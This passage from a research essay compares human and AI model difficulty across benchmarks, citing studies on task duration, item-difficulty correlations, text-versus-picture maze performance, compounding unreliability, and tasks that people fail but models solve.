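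In other kinds of work, the time a task takes people is a much weaker guide to whether models succeed. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to judge the output of 41 models on more than 6,000 job tasks that involve text. The output was usable without edits 60% of the time, and this success rate fell by only about 6.6 percentage points when a task took people ten times as long. With METR's usual slope, a tenfold increase in time divides the odds of success by about seven, which would lower 60% to 17%.

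Models succeeded less often on shorter tasks than METR's results would suggest. The curve fitted by Mertens and colleagues gives a success rate of only about 73% for a one-minute task. This is a rough estimate, because it averages over many older and weaker models and most of the tasks took hours. The workers also estimated the task times themselves, and errors in those times would make the curve look flatter than it really is. The researchers used GPT-4 to remove tasks on which a language model would save little time, so this sample has its own bias towards work that suits models.

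Studies of individual questions disagree. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) estimated how hard questions are for models, using the answers of more than 4,000 models to each of six sets of questions. It compared these estimates with presumed signs of difficulty for people, such as school grade, answer length and the number of reasoning steps. The highest correlations were 0.56 and 0.49, both in mathematics, and most were close to zero or negative. However, many of these measures are poor substitutes for testing people, since a question with a long answer is not necessarily hard for a person.

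Studies that did test people found more agreement between people and models. *HUME* (2025) reports a rank correlation of 0.52 between human and model performance on 19 language tasks. With so few tasks, the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. *The Shared Word* (2026) found that models generally did better on the Dutch word puzzles that more people solved. One model, Aya Expanse 32B, solved 46.8% of the puzzles on which all three human judgments were correct, but only 17.8% of those on which all three were wrong. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) found that math problems that people had rated as harder were usually harder for models too.

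Even picture puzzles can show this agreement. In Lin's study, people found 19 of 60 puzzles easy and 22 hard. Of the easy puzzles, both models solved eight and both missed five. Of the hard ones, both solved only two and both missed 16. Puzzles that were harder for people therefore tended to be harder for the models too, although the models did much worse than people overall.

The agreement does not hold when a comparison mixes different kinds of task. On the candidate questions for Humanity's First Exam, people scored 76% in mathematics and rule-following and 84% in vision. On the final questions, models scored 98% in mathematics and rule-following and 83% in vision. People's scores differ by only eight points, so the reversal comes mainly from models being much better at mathematics and rule-following than at vision. The researchers' search for questions that models fail may also have contributed.

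The time a task takes people can also predict what is hard for models better than what is easy for them. In *OSWorld 2.0*, 76.3% of the tasks that took people more than two hours were hard for models, but only 11.1% of the few tasks that took people under half an hour were easy for models.

### How the explanations combine

The choice of task types affects a benchmark score because models perform unevenly across them. Claude Opus 4.7 solves 90% of mazes presented as text and 31% of mazes presented as pictures, so a benchmark maker can get any score between the two by changing the mix of text and picture mazes.

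Unreliability can then widen the gap. Suppose a model is right 99% of the time on text questions and 90% on picture questions. If errors are independent, it gets four attempts in a row right 96% of the time on text and 66% on pictures, so the gap grows from nine points to 30. Real errors tend to recur on the same questions, so the gap would usually grow less than this. Unreliability also contributes to selection bias, because adversarial filtering keeps questions the model missed by chance along with those that reflect lasting weaknesses.

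Because of these effects, we can't give a single percentage for how much of the contrast comes from selection. The maze experiment isolates unevenness for two models on one task, and the comparison between METR's items and SimpleBench isolates the choice of questions among text tasks. Neither result can be extended to everything people do quickly.

### Tasks that people fail

The strongest objection to this comparison is that it defines "simple" by what is easy for people. People also fail tasks that are trivial for models. They would do very badly on a test of multiplying ten-digit numbers in five seconds, but nobody would conclude that they lack general intelligence. In a less artificial example, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 Dutch word puzzles on which all three human judgments were wrong.

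How a task is presented affects people's performance too. *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (2025) shows an ARC puzzle both as coloured grids and as a string of numbers, and notes that the numbers make it far harder for people. Someone who tested people only with the strings might conclude that people are bad at abstract reasoning.

This objection is a good reason not to treat an absurd-looking mistake as proof that a model understands nothing. The mistake looks absurd because the task is easy for people, but the same task may be hard for a system built differently. The published evidence may also be one-sided, because benchmark makers often discard the questions that people fail.

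It does not undermine the experiments that change only the presentation. These compare the model's results on the same problem, so the findings don't depend on how people would perform or on what counts as simple. Opus 4.7 could solve most of the mazes as text but failed most of them as pictures.

People usually want a model to do a task in the form in which they meet it, such as reading a dial on a wall or judging a customer's tone of voice. If a model misreads the dial, being good at multiplication doesn't make it more useful. But anyone deciding how to divide work between people and models needs to know where each fails. Kelly and colleagues could help by publishing models' scores on the 64 question families they dropped because too few people solved them.
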